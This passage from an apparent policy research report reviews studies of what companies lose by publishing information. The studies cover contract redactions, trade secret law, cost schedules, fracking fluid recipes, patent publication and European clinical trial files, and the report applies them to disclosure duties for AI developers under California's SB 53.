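| Avoid follow-up questions about unimportant items | 37% | 31% |
| Avoid scrutiny by regulators | 20% | 57% |
| Avoid scrutiny by shareholders and bondholders | 17% | 55% |

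Most of these executives were concerned about competitors, and small companies cited the need to protect secrets more often than large ones (64% versus 53%). But even more executives worried that disclosing something once would commit them to keep disclosing it. An AI developer has the same worry, because if it publishes a test result once, readers will ask for that result next time. A disclosure law weakens this reason to withhold information, but only for the items it covers.

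The researchers also interviewed 20 executives. Some didn't want to hand sensitive information to competitors "on a platter", even where competitors could work out part of it from trade journals or conferences. This complicates the argument that a company loses nothing by publishing what its rivals already know. A rival that has inferred something may still be unsure of it, and an official document would remove the doubt. However, the executives were describing a fear rather than harm they had experienced.

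The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks companies that sell them AI systems to fill in a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions, and keeps a public registry of the answers. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from government, and scored 39 completed FactSheets. Vendors worried that public records laws would let competitors see their answers. They were most protective of technical detail, such as how they write prompts or fine-tune a model. One said of its methods, "that's our edge", and some thought that a competitor could reverse-engineer their system from the documentation.

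The FactSheets did indeed give little technical detail. Of the 39, 22 got the lowest score on training data, and 21 gave no performance results. Of those 21, 18 mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. By contrast, 16 of the 39 got the highest score on what the system was for.

Fear of competitors doesn't explain all of these gaps. Many vendors left the field for their responsible AI strategy blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was in progress, though a real answer would seem to give rivals little advantage. Many couldn't describe the training data because they had built their product on another company's model and didn't know what data it was trained on. The vendor most worried about public records also said that sharing more with state and local governments had brought it better opportunities.

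Answers like these are weak evidence that disclosure causes real losses. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal didn't ask how much a company would lose, so an executive who expected a trivial loss counts the same as one who expected a disaster. A manager who withholds something also never learns what rivals would have done with it, so can't correct an exaggerated fear. Some reasons also sound more respectable than others, since protecting the company from competitors is part of a manager's job and hiding bad news from shareholders is not. Few executives admitted to hiding bad news, but Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal doubted that people would be candid about it and concluded that the motive was real, given how much the executives they interviewed cared about their careers.

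### What redaction costs with investors

Companies' actions are better evidence when they have a downside for the company. American companies must file contracts that matter to investors, such as a large supply agreement or a licence to a technology. Before April 2019, a company that wanted to redact part of a contract had to apply to the SEC and explain why investors didn't need the passage. *Redacted Disclosure* (Verrecchia and Weber, 2006) found that when the SEC agreed, the gap between the buying and selling price of the company's shares widened, traders could buy or sell fewer shares without moving the price, and fewer shares changed hands. This happens when traders suspect that the other side of a trade knows more than they do.

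Companies in competitive industries redacted more, which is consistent with a fear of rivals. Companies redacted less when issuing long-term debt, when doubts among investors would be especially expensive. So they seem to have weighed the benefit of hiding information from rivals against the risk of making investors doubt them.

*Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, 2016) reports a study by Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson of 2,199 companies that first sold shares to the public between 1996 and 2011. About 40% redacted at least one contract, typically removing prices, specifications, deadlines or milestone payments. These companies were younger, spent more on research, had venture capital backing and faced more competition. They took 13 days longer on average to go public than companies that redacted nothing.

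Companies that redacted also got less for their shares. New shares usually close their first day above the price the company sold them for, by an average of 21% in this sample, and the company would have raised more by selling at the higher price. The gap was about seven percentage points larger for companies that redacted, after controlling for other known influences. A company selling $100 million of shares would give up about $7 million more to the first buyers.

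If the redactions caused this discount and the companies expected it, then those that redacted must have thought secrecy was worth at least that much. The discount is the closest these studies come to a market price for proprietary cost, and it is fairly large. But the companies that redacted may also have been harder to value for reasons the controls missed, in which case investors would have paid less for them anyway. The discount also doesn't measure what secrecy was worth to the other 60%, which either had no sensitive contracts or didn't think redacting them was worth the price.

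Over the next three years, the companies that redacted had higher profits and faster sales growth than others in their industries. Boone takes this as a sign that secrecy helped them, and it may have, but a company with something worth hiding is likely to do well anyway. The more telling evidence is that people who had owned shares before the offering sold them more slowly at companies that had redacted, which would be odd if they knew that the missing passages contained bad news.

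### Changes in trade secret law

It is hard to tell whether a company's competitors, its products or its bad news make it secretive, because all three tend to change together. In *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure*, Li, Lin and Zhang (2018) addressed this problem by using court decisions on the "inevitable disclosure doctrine", which lets a company stop a former employee from taking a new job that would inevitably involve using its trade secrets. Courts in different American states adopted the doctrine in different years, so the researchers could compare companies in a state that had just adopted it with companies elsewhere.

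The doctrine indirectly increases the competitive harm of publishing. If a rival can learn who a company's customers are by hiring one of its salespeople, the company gains little by leaving their names out of its annual report. Once a court blocks the hiring, the report becomes one of the rival's best remaining sources. Companies responded to the doctrine by naming fewer customers, especially in industries that new competitors could easily enter. A ruling about employment gives managers no obvious new reason to hide bad news, so their response is some of the best evidence that fear of competitors by itself makes companies withhold information.

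Kim, Su and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Trade Secrets Law on Stock Price Synchronicity*, found a similar fall in what companies disclosed about customers and products after states recognised the doctrine. But the companies also increased other voluntary disclosure, apparently replacing information that rivals could use with information that served investors and was less useful to rivals. A reader who measured only how much these companies published might have missed the change. The same could happen with a safety document that grows longer every year while its sections on methods get shorter.

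Saavedra (2023), in *Do firms follow the SEC's confidential treatment protocols?*, reports that a 2018 study of redaction by Glaeser found companies were more likely to ask the SEC for confidential treatment if trade secrecy was part of their strategy, or if their state had adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that protects such secrets. This fits the same explanation, because a secret is worth more when the law protects it, and publishing it destroys that protection.

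California, where Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have their headquarters, has rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine, as Written Description's *Contigiani, Barankay & Hsu on the Innovation Costs of Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine* (2018) notes. By Li and colleagues' reasoning, this should lower the proprietary cost of a safety document, because rivals can already learn a good deal by hiring one another's researchers. However, a published document reaches every competitor at once, including foreign companies that would struggle to hire from California, while a researcher takes what they know to one new employer and is still barred from sharing trade secrets.

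### Telling secrets from bad news

Verrecchia and Weber also found that companies were more likely to redact when they were losing money. A struggling company may be especially vulnerable to its rivals (a proprietary cost), or it may have more to hide from its owners (an agency motive). Outsiders cannot tell from the redactions which reason applies.

Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Lixin Su tried to separate them in *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* They needed a measure of bad news that managers knew but hadn't published, so they used short selling. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, and they research companies closely and often learn the same things as managers. The researchers calculated how much short selling each company attracted beyond what its ordinary characteristics would explain. When this figure was high, the share price tended to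 do badly later, insiders bought less of the company's stock, and the company was more likely to have overstated its accounts. The measure therefore seems to pick up hidden bad news.

Companies with more of this unexplained short selling asked for more redactions in the following quarter, even after the researchers controlled for the competition each company faced. The link was stronger where the chief executive's pay depended more on the share price, where the risk of lawsuits was lower, and where large investors monitored management less closely. Managers at such companies have more to gain from hiding bad news and are less likely to be caught.

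Redactions made when short selling was high also tended to precede poor profits and share returns, while those made when it was low tended to precede good ones. Bao and colleagues conclude that companies redact both to protect secrets and to hide bad news. This helps reconcile the studies, since the newly listed companies that Boone and colleagues examined may mostly have had secrets to protect, while the loss-making companies in Verrecchia and Weber's sample may have had both secrets and bad news.

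The study doesn't show what share of redactions hide bad news, and its measure of bad news is indirect. A company in trouble can also have real secrets, perhaps in a rescue contract. But all of these companies had to persuade the SEC before they could redact anything, and the SEC evidently still approved some requests made for reasons other than protecting secrets, whereas SB 53 doesn't require companies to get approval.

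A study of a 2012 law also suggests that managers may withhold information for their own benefit. The JOBS Act let a new class of companies disclose less when they first sold shares to the public. *The JOBS Act and Information Uncertainty in IPO Firms* found evidence that companies used the law to avoid revealing executive pay, information that would not help a rival copy a product. Stanford GSB's account of the research reports that investors underpriced these companies' shares by an average of 7%, or about $10 million per company. Managers who keep their pay private in this way do so at the owners' expense, so a company's willingness to pay for secrecy doesn't prove that it has trade secrets.

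Besides guarding against rivals and hiding bad news, companies may withhold information because their lenders ask them to. Saavedra hand-collected a sample of companies' loan agreements and found that almost 73% withheld information, usually by listing the lender's fees in a separate letter that the borrower never filed. Less than 1% mentioned asking the SEC for permission. Using seven of these letters, Saavedra estimated that the hidden fees cost borrowers 1.11% of the loan a year, on top of an average interest margin of 2.80%. Borrowers with unusually expensive loans or no credit rating were more likely to withhold something, perhaps out of embarrassment. But the evidence also suggested that lenders had asked for secrecy so that their other customers couldn't see the terms and demand the same.

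Both findings could apply to AI developers. A company that licenses data or tests to a developer may want the terms kept private, and the developer may then describe the passage as its own trade secret. A developer could also publish a short framework that refers to internal policies for the details. The framework would show no redactions, so the developer might not think it had any to justify.

### When the SEC stopped approving redactions in advance

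In April 2019 the SEC began to let companies redact passages from contracts without applying first. A company could still redact a passage only if publishing it would be competitively harmful and the passage was immaterial, meaning that it wouldn't matter to a reasonable investor's decision. *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) calls these two conditions "inherently contradictory", because a fact that could help a competitor take a company's business is likely to matter to its investors too.

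They checked this with contracts filed between January 2007 and April 2019. Share prices took longer to reflect a company's value after it filed a redacted contract than after it filed an unredacted one. Insiders also traded noticeably more shares right after a redacted filing. If the redacted passages had been unimportant, they would not have given insiders a reason to trade more.

SMU Cox, the business school where Yoon teaches, reports in *Redacted* (2023) that companies redacted 23% more often after the change. Insiders also traded more around redacted filings, though share prices didn't adjust any more slowly. The companies that started redacting tended to be profitable, spend heavily on research and file many contracts.

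These results support two explanations. Profitable companies with large research budgets are the most likely to have secrets, and some may previously have thought the application too much trouble. The rise in insider trading suggests that companies also began to remove things that the SEC would have made them publish. The 2019 rule covered every company at once, so the researchers had no unaffected group to compare with, and the pandemic followed within a year. The 23% is therefore a rough guide to what happens when a regulator stops checking in advance, and it doesn't measure how many redactions were unjustified.

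The SEC loosened the rule again soon afterwards, a change that Cooley PubCo (2020) discussed that December. Troutman's *SEC Eliminates "Competitive Harm" Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts* explains that a company may now redact immaterial information that it customarily and actually treats as private, whether or not publishing it would do any harm. A redaction made since then therefore doesn't imply that the company claimed competitive harm.

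California's SB 53 is stricter than the SEC's current rule in one respect and looser in two. It is stricter because a developer can't withhold information just by saying that it always keeps it private; the information must be a trade secret. But SB 53 has no equivalent of the SEC's immateriality condition, so a developer may remove a real trade secret however much it matters to the public. Mondaq notes that the SEC's staff can also ask for the full contract after a company files a redacted one and make the company file a corrected version, whereas SB 53 assigns no official to do this.

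### How safety documents differ from contracts

The passages that companies remove from contracts are mostly commercial facts, such as prices or delivery dates, which lose their value as the contract runs out. A safety document is more likely to describe a method, which a rival could reuse on every model it trains. Publishing one such passage could therefore harm a company more than publishing anything in a supply agreement, and the vendors who spoke to Kuehnert and colleagues did worry most about their methods. But a method for testing or restraining a model doesn't necessarily win customers. A developer may even want rivals to copy a good safeguard, since an accident at one company could bring tighter regulation for all of them.

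Safety documents also contain a kind of bad news that these researchers' methods would misclassify. Bao and colleagues could identify redactions that hid bad news because the companies did badly later. Suppose a developer removes a finding that its model can help someone build a weapon. The finding is bad news for the public, but it may concern the developer's most capable and most profitable model. If the developer then did well, a test based on profits or share prices would classify the redaction as protecting a secret.

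Investors would also do less to discourage such a redaction. A company that hides a bad contract deceives its shareholders, so they pay less for its shares, and the large ones watch its managers more closely. But shareholders may benefit when a developer hides a danger that would fall mainly on other people. A developer may also be able to show private investors the full document in confidence, which would avoid the drop in share price that companies face when they redact a public filing.

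A more basic limitation is that these studies record what companies do, and sometimes what they pay, to avoid disclosure. None of them examines what a competitor would have done with the redacted information. To measure the loss from publication, researchers need cases in which companies had to publish and their rivals could act on what they read.

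## What happened to competition when laws forced firms to publish

When a law makes some companies publish information but not others, researchers can compare the two groups to see how publishing affected profits and research. These natural experiments come closer to measuring proprietary cost than surveys or redaction records do. The main ones concern company accounts, factory costs, patent applications and the chemicals that gas companies pump into shale. Competitors usually gained something from what they read. It is harder to establish what the disclosing companies lost, partly because they often had some choice about what to reveal.

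### Whether competitors read each other's filings

Publishing a document can hurt a company's competitive position only if competitors read it. Bernard, Blackburne and Thornock (2020), in *Information flows among rivals and corporate investment*, tracked which companies obtained which rivals' public filings. They found that companies do read rivals' filings, and that this reading helps to predict later mergers and acquisitions, as well as how much a company invests relative to the rival and in what. Some companies seem to have used the filings to make their products more different from the rival's, which would usually hurt the publisher less than copying.

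This doesn't prove that the filings changed anyone's plans. Bernard and colleagues found that companies read more filings when they have opportunities to invest, so a company that has already decided to expand may read its rivals' filings as a routine check. But competitors may still read a document written for investors or the public.

### Factory costs in South Korea

Until 2003, listed South Korean companies had to publish a schedule that divided their manufacturing costs into raw materials, labour and overheads. From 2004 they could leave it out. Berger, Choi and Tomar (2019), in *Breaking it Down*, asked Korean managers how they used competitors' schedules. A company that paid more for materials than its competitors might look for suppliers in cheaper countries, and one with higher labour costs might move production abroad. Most of the 32 managers who answered a survey agreed that competitors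 couldn't reconstruct the schedule from other sources.

The Korean change is a good test of the argument that publication costs little because the documents already exist. Until 2006, accounting standards required companies to prepare the schedule even if they did not publish it. A company that stopped publishing in 2004 therefore saved little on paperwork at first, so any large gain in profit must have had another source.

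*Breaking it Down* (final version, 2024) reports that profitability rose by 1.6 percentage points after companies withheld the schedule. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Berger teaches, the productivity of these companies rose by 6–7% compared with companies that kept publishing it.

The main problem with this result is that companies chose whether to disclose. A company that has just found a cheaper way to make its product has more reason to hide its costs, and its profits would have risen anyway. In the 2019 draft, Berger and colleagues found that companies with unusual cost structures or large market shares were more likely to withhold. This is consistent with a fear of competitors, but it also means that the two groups differed from the start. Korea made ten other schedules optional at the same time, which could also have had an effect. And companies that withheld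 could still read the schedules of those that didn't, an advantage that disappears when every company must disclose. The 1.6 points therefore probably overstate what a company loses under a mandate that also covers its competitors.

An experiment with 1,257 managers of listed American companies avoids self-selection. All of them read a briefing on the benefits and drawbacks of disclosure, and half also read about a hypothetical rule that would make them publish a cost breakdown. Chicago Booth reports that the second group cut investment in finding cheaper ways to operate by almost 2%, but didn't cut spending on new products, which a cost breakdown reveals less about. The managers were dividing up an imaginary budget, so the size of the cut is less informative than which spending they cut.

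### Company accounts in Europe

Several European countries make private companies publish financial statements, and require more from companies above certain sizes. Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019), in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, used these size thresholds to estimate the effect of having to publish. They found that fewer companies innovated and the average company spent less on innovation, but total spending across an industry didn't fall. Competitors, suppliers and customers, especially larger ones, learned from the accounts, and innovation became concentrated in fewer and mostly larger companies.

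The decline was greatest among small companies in niche markets with few competitors, according to Chicago Booth's *Mandated Financial Disclosure Leads to Fewer Innovative Companies*. This makes sense because a company that sells one product in a small market reveals a good deal about that market just by publishing its profit.

Comparisons based on size thresholds are less reliable if other legal duties begin at the same size, since those duties could also discourage innovation. Breuer and colleagues therefore also studied Germany, which barely enforced its publication rule until a 2007 reform, and found similar results. The reform had little to do with size thresholds, so those duties are unlikely to explain both findings.

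Bernard (2016), in *Is the risk of product market predation a cost of disclosure?*, used the same German reform to study a more aggressive use of accounts, known as predation. A company with plenty of cash can cut its prices, or spend heavily on advertising, until a weaker competitor has to leave the market. This works best against a company that is short of money, which competitors can see in its accounts. Most private German companies ignored the publication rule before the reform made that expensive. Bernard found that companies with tighter finances were more likely to have ignored it.

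This is evidence that firms feared predation, not that predation occurred. A company in financial trouble might also want to hide its accounts from lenders, suppliers or customers. Shroff (2016), in a published discussion of the paper, treats the avoidance as Bernard's finding and the risk of predation as an interpretation of it.

In Europe, small companies lost the most and large ones gained. SB 53 would tend to have the opposite effect because it places lighter duties on smaller developers. A safety document is also unlikely to reveal that a developer is short of cash, although details of its computing power could reveal that it can't afford to match a rival's next model.

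### Recipes for fracking fluid

Fracking companies pump water, sand and chemicals into shale to crack it and release gas. The chemicals typically make up only 2–3% of the fluid, but the choice of chemicals can greatly affect how much gas a well yields. These recipes are technical knowledge that a competitor can copy, so they are a better comparison for AI than company accounts are.

Pennsylvania changed its rules in two steps, so researchers can see recipes from before and after competitors had easy access to them. From February 2011, drillers had to report each well's chemicals and their concentrations to the state. The reports were public, but readers had to either book a visit to a regional office three or four weeks ahead, where they could go through about 25 paper files a day, or pay for a database that was often 18 months behind. In April 2012 the state made drillers use FracFocus,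 a public website. Production figures for each well were already available, so competitors could now match recipes to results.

Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by Viewing?*, recovered the earlier reports and assembled recipes for 4,862 wells. They scored the similarity of each pair of wells from 0, for no chemicals in common, to 1, for indistinguishable fluids. If A is the share of the first well's recipe made up of chemicals also used in the second, and B is the same share for the second well, the score is AB ÷ (A + B − AB). For example, if A is 0.8 and B is 0.5, the score is 0.44.

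Pairs of wells from different drillers scored about 0.2 lower on similarity than pairs from the same driller. When the second driller could have read the first one's recipe before fracturing its own well, the score was 0.009–0.013 higher than when the recipe was not yet public. This comparison helps separate the effect of publication from drillers settling on the same chemicals anyway, and it suggests that publication closed only about 5–7% of the gap between drillers. But the 11.8 million pairs overlap heavily because they come from fewer than 5,000 wells, and the margins of error in the working paper's table don't yet correct for this.

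Fetter and colleagues then asked whether copying increased output. For each well, they measured how similar its recipe was to other drillers' recent recipes, giving more weight to drillers with productive wells and measuring similarity to public and non-public recipes separately. Wells with recipes more similar to the public recipes of productive drillers produced more gas. For an otherwise average well drilled by a company called Hunt in the northeast of the state, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this similarity raised predicted output in the first six months from 403,000 to 520,000 cubic feet of gas per foot of well, or 29%. Similarity to non-public recipes made no detectable difference to output.

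The 29% is the difference between wells that closely resembled the best public recipes and wells that didn't. Publication itself made recipes only slightly more alike, so the average gain from the law was probably much smaller.

Copying a productive driller's recipe was associated with higher output only when the recipe was public and came from the same region. This is puzzling, because the rock responds the same way whether or not the engineer has read about the recipe. In an unfinished draft from 2021, Fetter and colleagues suggest that location explains the pattern. Shale is harder in northeastern Pennsylvania than in the southwest, and a public record shows where a recipe worked. An engineer who knows that a recipe suited similar rock may also make other adjustments that never appear in the records. Fetter and colleagues think this is plausible but do not claim to have shown that disclosure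 caused the higher output.

Drillers could also learn about each other's recipes through the contractors they often hire to fracture their wells. Recipes from two drillers that used the same contractor scored 0.10 higher for similarity, about eight to eleven times the effect of publication. Some of this may reflect contractors using their favourite products, but it supports the claim that competitors already know much of what a disclosure law reveals. Publication still added something, and the effect of sharing a contractor was about a fifth smaller where the earlier recipe was public.

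### Whether drillers stopped experimenting

A driller that expects competitors to copy a successful recipe has less reason to pay for trying new ones. To measure experimentation, Fetter and colleagues compared each recipe with those of the 1,000 most recent wells and counted it as an experiment if it didn't fit any cluster of similar recipes. Experiments fell from 6.6% of wells before April 2012 to 3.8% afterwards. The fall was especially large among the most productive drillers, whose experiments competitors copied most often. Nobody copied the experiments of the least productive quarter in either period.

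This is the most worrying result for anyone designing a disclosure law, but it is less secure than the evidence of copying. It comes from comparing drillers before and after the rule, without a comparison group that the rule didn't cover. Companies in any young industry may experiment less as they learn what works. Drillers in the sample used 96 chemicals for the first time in 2012, 62 in 2013 and 34 in 2014. That looks more like a gradual slowdown than a sudden reaction, though a count of first appearances tends to fall as records build up.

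Public reaction could also have played a part. Fetter and colleagues cite separate work by Fetter showing that drillers used fewer toxic chemicals after disclosure laws took effect. If drillers avoided unusual chemicals because neighbours might object, they would have experimented less even if no competitor copied anything.

Drillers may also have continued some experiments without disclosing them. The recipes include only chemicals that drillers identified, and the law let them withhold a chemical's identity as a trade secret. A driller would have most reason to withhold a new chemical that worked well. If more drillers did so once the reports were easy to read, part of the measured decline in experiments would reflect reduced disclosure.

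### How often drillers claimed trade secrets

In *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids*, Underhill, Allison and colleagues (2024) found that drillers used the exemption to withhold at least one chemical on 83% of the forms filed on FracFocus across the United States between 2014 and 2022. The share rose from 79.3% to 87.5% over that period. Drillers usually withheld between 10% and 25% of a form's entries, so most of a recipe remained visible. Companies have wide discretion over what to call a trade secret, because there is no federal oversight and little or none in the states.

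In 2016, FracFocus changed its default form to give firms less reason to withhold information. The traditional form linked each chemical to the commercial product that contained it, which could help a competitor work out the product's formula. The new form listed products and chemicals separately. Earlier filings gave good reason to expect this to work. Some firms had already used the separate layout voluntarily, and only 56% of those forms withheld anything, compared with 91% of traditional forms.

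The improvement didn't last. *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18* (Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi, 2020) found that in the summer after the change, companies withheld a chemical on 76% of the new forms and 93% of the traditional ones. By the last quarter of 2018, they did so on 88% of the new forms and 85% of the traditional ones. The companies that had volunteered for the new layout were probably more open to begin with. The new form was designed to prevent competitors from reconstructing a product, so fear of that can't easily explain why withholding returned to its old level. Habit or a wish to avoid public concern may also have been important.

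In the Pennsylvania study, drillers became more alike even though these exemptions let them withhold their most valuable chemicals, so a right to redact doesn't stop competitors from learning. Without the exemptions, competitors might have learned more, and the proprietary cost to the leading drillers might have been higher.

### Patent applications after 18 months

Before the American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999, the US patent office kept applications secret until it granted the patent. Under the act, it began to publish most applications 18 months after filing, though inventors who don't seek patents abroad can opt out.

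Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) estimate in *Patent Publication and Innovation* that the law brought publication forward by about a year and a half. They compared American patents with "twin" European patents that the law didn't affect. After the change, later inventors cited the American patents more often and sooner. Inventors also abandoned fewer applications, and very similar patents overlapped less, which suggests that companies wasted less effort duplicating each other's inventions. In a working-paper version, Hegde and colleagues report that research spending rose by 4% at companies whose wait for a patent had been one standard deviation longer.

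Citations are an imperfect measure of learning. European applications were already public after 18 months, so someone determined to follow a competitor could often have read the European version. Some of the extra citations may reflect that the American one was easier to find.

Even if a disclosure law increases innovation on average, it can reduce it at some companies. Kim and Valentine (2021), in *The innovation consequences of mandatory patent disclosures*, found that innovation increased at companies whose rivals revealed more because of the law, and decreased at companies whose own disclosures reached their competitors. The law took effect as the dot-com boom was collapsing, so companies with a lot to reveal may have cut back for other reasons, particularly if many of them were in technology. Still, this is the clearest evidence that the same rule can help some companies and harm others,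 as economic models of unequal competitors predict.

Publication can also help the inventor. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* found that after the law took effect, biomedical companies licensed their inventions about 10 months sooner, presumably because buyers could learn of them earlier. But an inventor with a patent can charge others for using the invention and sue those who copy it. An AI developer that publishes an unpatented method gives up its secret without gaining these rights.

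### When a private loss is a loss to society

When a firm loses profit because it had to publish information, society as a whole loses only if something of value disappears, such as an invention that nobody now makes. If a competitor uses the information to produce the same goods more cheaply, the competitor and its customers may gain more than the firm loses.

In Korea, publication seems to have both transferred profits between companies and caused a loss to the economy as a whole. It let companies see where they were less efficient than their competitors, so part of what the leaders lost must have gone to others. Berger and colleagues found that the spread of profits within an industry widened by 5.9% when the share of companies withholding their cost schedule rose by one standard deviation. Keeping costs secret therefore helps leaders stay ahead. But companies that withheld the schedule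 also became more productive. If secrecy caused those gains, they suggest that publication had discouraged useful improvements, which would be a real loss to the economy.

In Europe, total spending on innovation didn't fall, so the loss to society was smaller than the losses of individual companies. Society may still have lost something, because small niche companies may pursue ideas that large ones would ignore.

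Publication can raise output even when no company copies another's methods. Mary Lee found that industries became more productive when companies had to disclose how much of their production capacity they were using. This came partly from better coordination, since a company that knows its competitors have idle factories is less likely to build a new one.

Fracking experiments fell from 6.6 per 100 wells before the rule to 3.8 afterwards. A rough calculation can assume that disclosure caused the entire fall and that all experiments are equally valuable and cost nothing. Each remaining experiment would then have to produce about 74% more total benefit for the industry to break even, with the extra coming from improvements to other companies' wells. That is quite possible if several competitors copy each success. The required increase is larger if the lost experiments were the best ones, which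 the sharp fall among the top drillers suggests, and smaller if experiments are expensive. Fetter and colleagues don't estimate the overall effect, partly because it is hard to value a single experiment.

The gains from copying also tend to come sooner than the losses. Weak drillers can adopt the best existing recipe within months, but it may take years for anyone to notice that nobody has found a better one. A study that ends soon after a disclosure law takes effect will therefore tend to overstate the law's net benefit.

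Companies exposed to earlier patent publication spent more on research, while drillers appear to have experimented less. Legal protection probably explains much of this difference, because the drillers kept their mixtures secret instead of patenting them. In an earlier survey that Fetter and colleagues cite, managers of petroleum laboratories considered secrecy effective for 57% of their new processes and patents for only 37%. When secrecy is a company's main protection, publication removes more of the reward for inventing. In this respect, AI developers' unpatented methods are more like fracking fluid recipes than patented inventions.

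Safety methods are a partial exception. A developer that tests its models because it fears an accident, or because a law requires it to, still has that reason after competitors read about the test. If they copy a good test, the public is safer. But a better safeguard can also give its developer a commercial advantage, for example by letting it release a model sooner than its competitors can. Publishing the safeguard would remove that advantage, and the developer might spend less on the next one.

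The effect on competitors is also only part of a disclosure law's value. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, studied fracking disclosure laws across American states and found that surface water contamination fell by 9–14%. Drillers spilled less wastewater, apparently because the information helped local campaigns put pressure on them. Legislators should weigh this benefit against any competitive advantage drillers lost, even though it doesn't compensate the drillers themselves. The finding also weakens the case for reporting only to a regulator, since campaigners couldn't have used a confidential report.

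### How detailed and how fresh the information was

| What the law made public | Level of detail | How soon competitors could read it |
|---|---|---|
| European company accounts | Totals for the whole company | Yearly |
| Korean cost schedules | Materials, labour and overheads for the whole company | Yearly |
| American patent applications | A description of one invention | 18 months after filing |
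| Pennsylvania fracking recipes | Each chemical in each well, except those withheld as trade secrets | Usually 49 days after the well was finished (the median) |

Less detailed disclosures sometimes did more harm. European accounts contain no technical knowledge, yet publishing them discouraged some small companies from innovating, while detailed patents were associated with more research on average. A number can do more damage than pages of technical description if a competitor can use it to answer their most pressing question, such as whether a market is worth entering.

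Technical knowledge seems to be more valuable when it is recent. The link between output and similarity to public recipes was strongest when Fetter and colleagues considered only wells from the previous 180 days, and about a fifth weaker when they included wells from the previous 720 days. Because the longer period also includes the newest wells, these figures don't show how quickly a recipe loses its value, but they suggest that a delay of several months would protect the publisher somewhat. Leading AI developers replace their models in less than the 18 months it takes for patent applications to be published. A delay that long would protect most of what a safety document reveals about a particular model, but it would also make the document useless to anyone who wanted to know whether that model was safe to use.

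How much detail firms publish depends on enforcement as well as the wording of the law. Dyer, Glaeser and colleagues found that some American patent examiners are much more lenient than others about how well an application has to explain the invention, and that patents granted by the lenient examiners contain markedly poorer explanations. A developer writing its own framework under California's SB 53 can be vaguer than a patent applicant because it has no examiner. It can also be vaguer than a driller, because SB 53 only lists subjects to cover, while FracFocus asks drillers for the name, identification number and concentration of every chemical.

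### How far a safety document resembles a recipe

A frontier AI framework is more like the Korean cost schedule than a fluid recipe. Competitors can't put most of it into a product, but they can compare their own practices with the publisher's and see where they are doing too little or too much. A developer that learns its rivals test less thoroughly for a danger might point this out to improve its reputation, or do less testing itself to save money.

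Pennsylvania's fracking records let drillers see both what went into a competitor's well and how much gas came out. A system card also gives fresh information about a particular product, but it usually reports the results, as test scores, and leaves out most of what the developer did to achieve them.

The resemblance is strongest where a document describes a safeguard and reports how well it worked. Suppose a developer explains how it trained a filter to block questions about biological weapons, how many dangerous requests the filter stopped and how many harmless ones it blocked by mistake. A competitor could adopt the method without repeating the failed attempts behind it. The same is true of a new test for deception, if the developer includes enough instructions to repeat it. These are also the passages that outside researchers most need for checking a developer's claims, so removing them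 to protect the developer harms the public more than removing a sentence about computing power would.

The drillers who benefited had similar rock and the means to use what they read. For an AI developer, the competitors most like them are the few companies with comparable models, computing power and staff. These companies are also the most likely to know a method already, because they hire from one another and may use the same outside evaluators, much as drillers shared contractors. Publishing a method therefore hurts a developer most when the method is recent and works, and a close competitor could use it at once but hasn't already learned it elsewhere.

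## Medicines, pesticides and tobacco: publishing files already held by regulators

Before selling a new medicine, a company must show a regulator that the medicine works and is acceptably safe, mainly by submitting the full results of its clinical trials. Regulators used to keep most of these files secret, but Europe began publishing them in 2016 and Canada in 2019. The companies had already written and submitted the reports, so apart from the work of redacting them, publication could hurt a company only through what readers did with them. Supporters of the AI laws have a very similar situation in mind when they say that publishing existing documents is a small burden.

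### How Europe publishes a drug company's trials

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines for the EU. Under its Policy 0070, adopted in October 2014, it publishes the clinical data that companies have submitted since January 2015. EMA's *Clinical data publication* lists what this includes: a critical overview of the trials, a detailed summary, and a report on each study, with its protocol, its statistical methods and the blank form for recording each patient's data. The agency publishes these documents even if it rejects the medicine or the company withdraws its application. It leaves out the parts of the file that aren't clinical data, such as how the company makes the drug.

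The agency presumes that clinical data are generally not commercially confidential. A company that wants to redact a passage must mark it and justify the redaction in a table. The passage must contain information that isn't already public and whose release "may undermine the legitimate economic interest" of the company. Agency staff accept or reject each proposed redaction, and the company revises its documents to match. The agency then publishes the documents with the accepted redactions blacked out.

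Publishing these reports takes some work even though they already exist. EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers the first 54 files. Fourteen failed the agency's initial check, most often because the company had named its documents incorrectly. For 19 files, the company's final version wasn't fit to publish, usually because of mistakes in removing patients' personal data. The agency once published a document with redactions that readers could see through, and took it down within 48 hours after a member of the public noticed.

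Publication was also slow. The agency aimed to publish each file within 60 days of the European Commission's decision on the medicine, but didn't have enough staff. The first files it processed were for medicines its expert committee had ruled on in September 2015, and it published nothing until October 2016. For files published up to April 2021, the median wait after the decision was 511 days.

### What companies tried to remove

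In the first year, the agency published 3,279 documents totalling 1,308,244 pages. Companies proposed commercial redactions in 28 of the 54 files, and the agency accepted at least one redaction in 19 of them. Only 134 pages, about one in 10,000, had a commercial redaction.

Companies made 454 separate proposals to keep information secret, of which the agency accepted 109, or 24%. It turned down 216 at least partly because the company hadn't justified them well enough, and 172 because the information was already public. Those 172 refusals support the claim that rivals can already find much of what is in such documents. They also show that companies claimed secrecy for public information, perhaps because nobody there had checked.

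| What the agency let companies remove | Number of redactions |
|---|---|
| The exact composition of the medicine | 39 |
| Details of laboratory methods | 24 |
| Plans for future development | 18 |
| Contracts with suppliers | 11 |
| Details of manufacturing | 6 |
| Payments to trial volunteers | 5 |
| Standards for how the medicine dissolves | 4 |
| Number of patients using it in each country | 2 |

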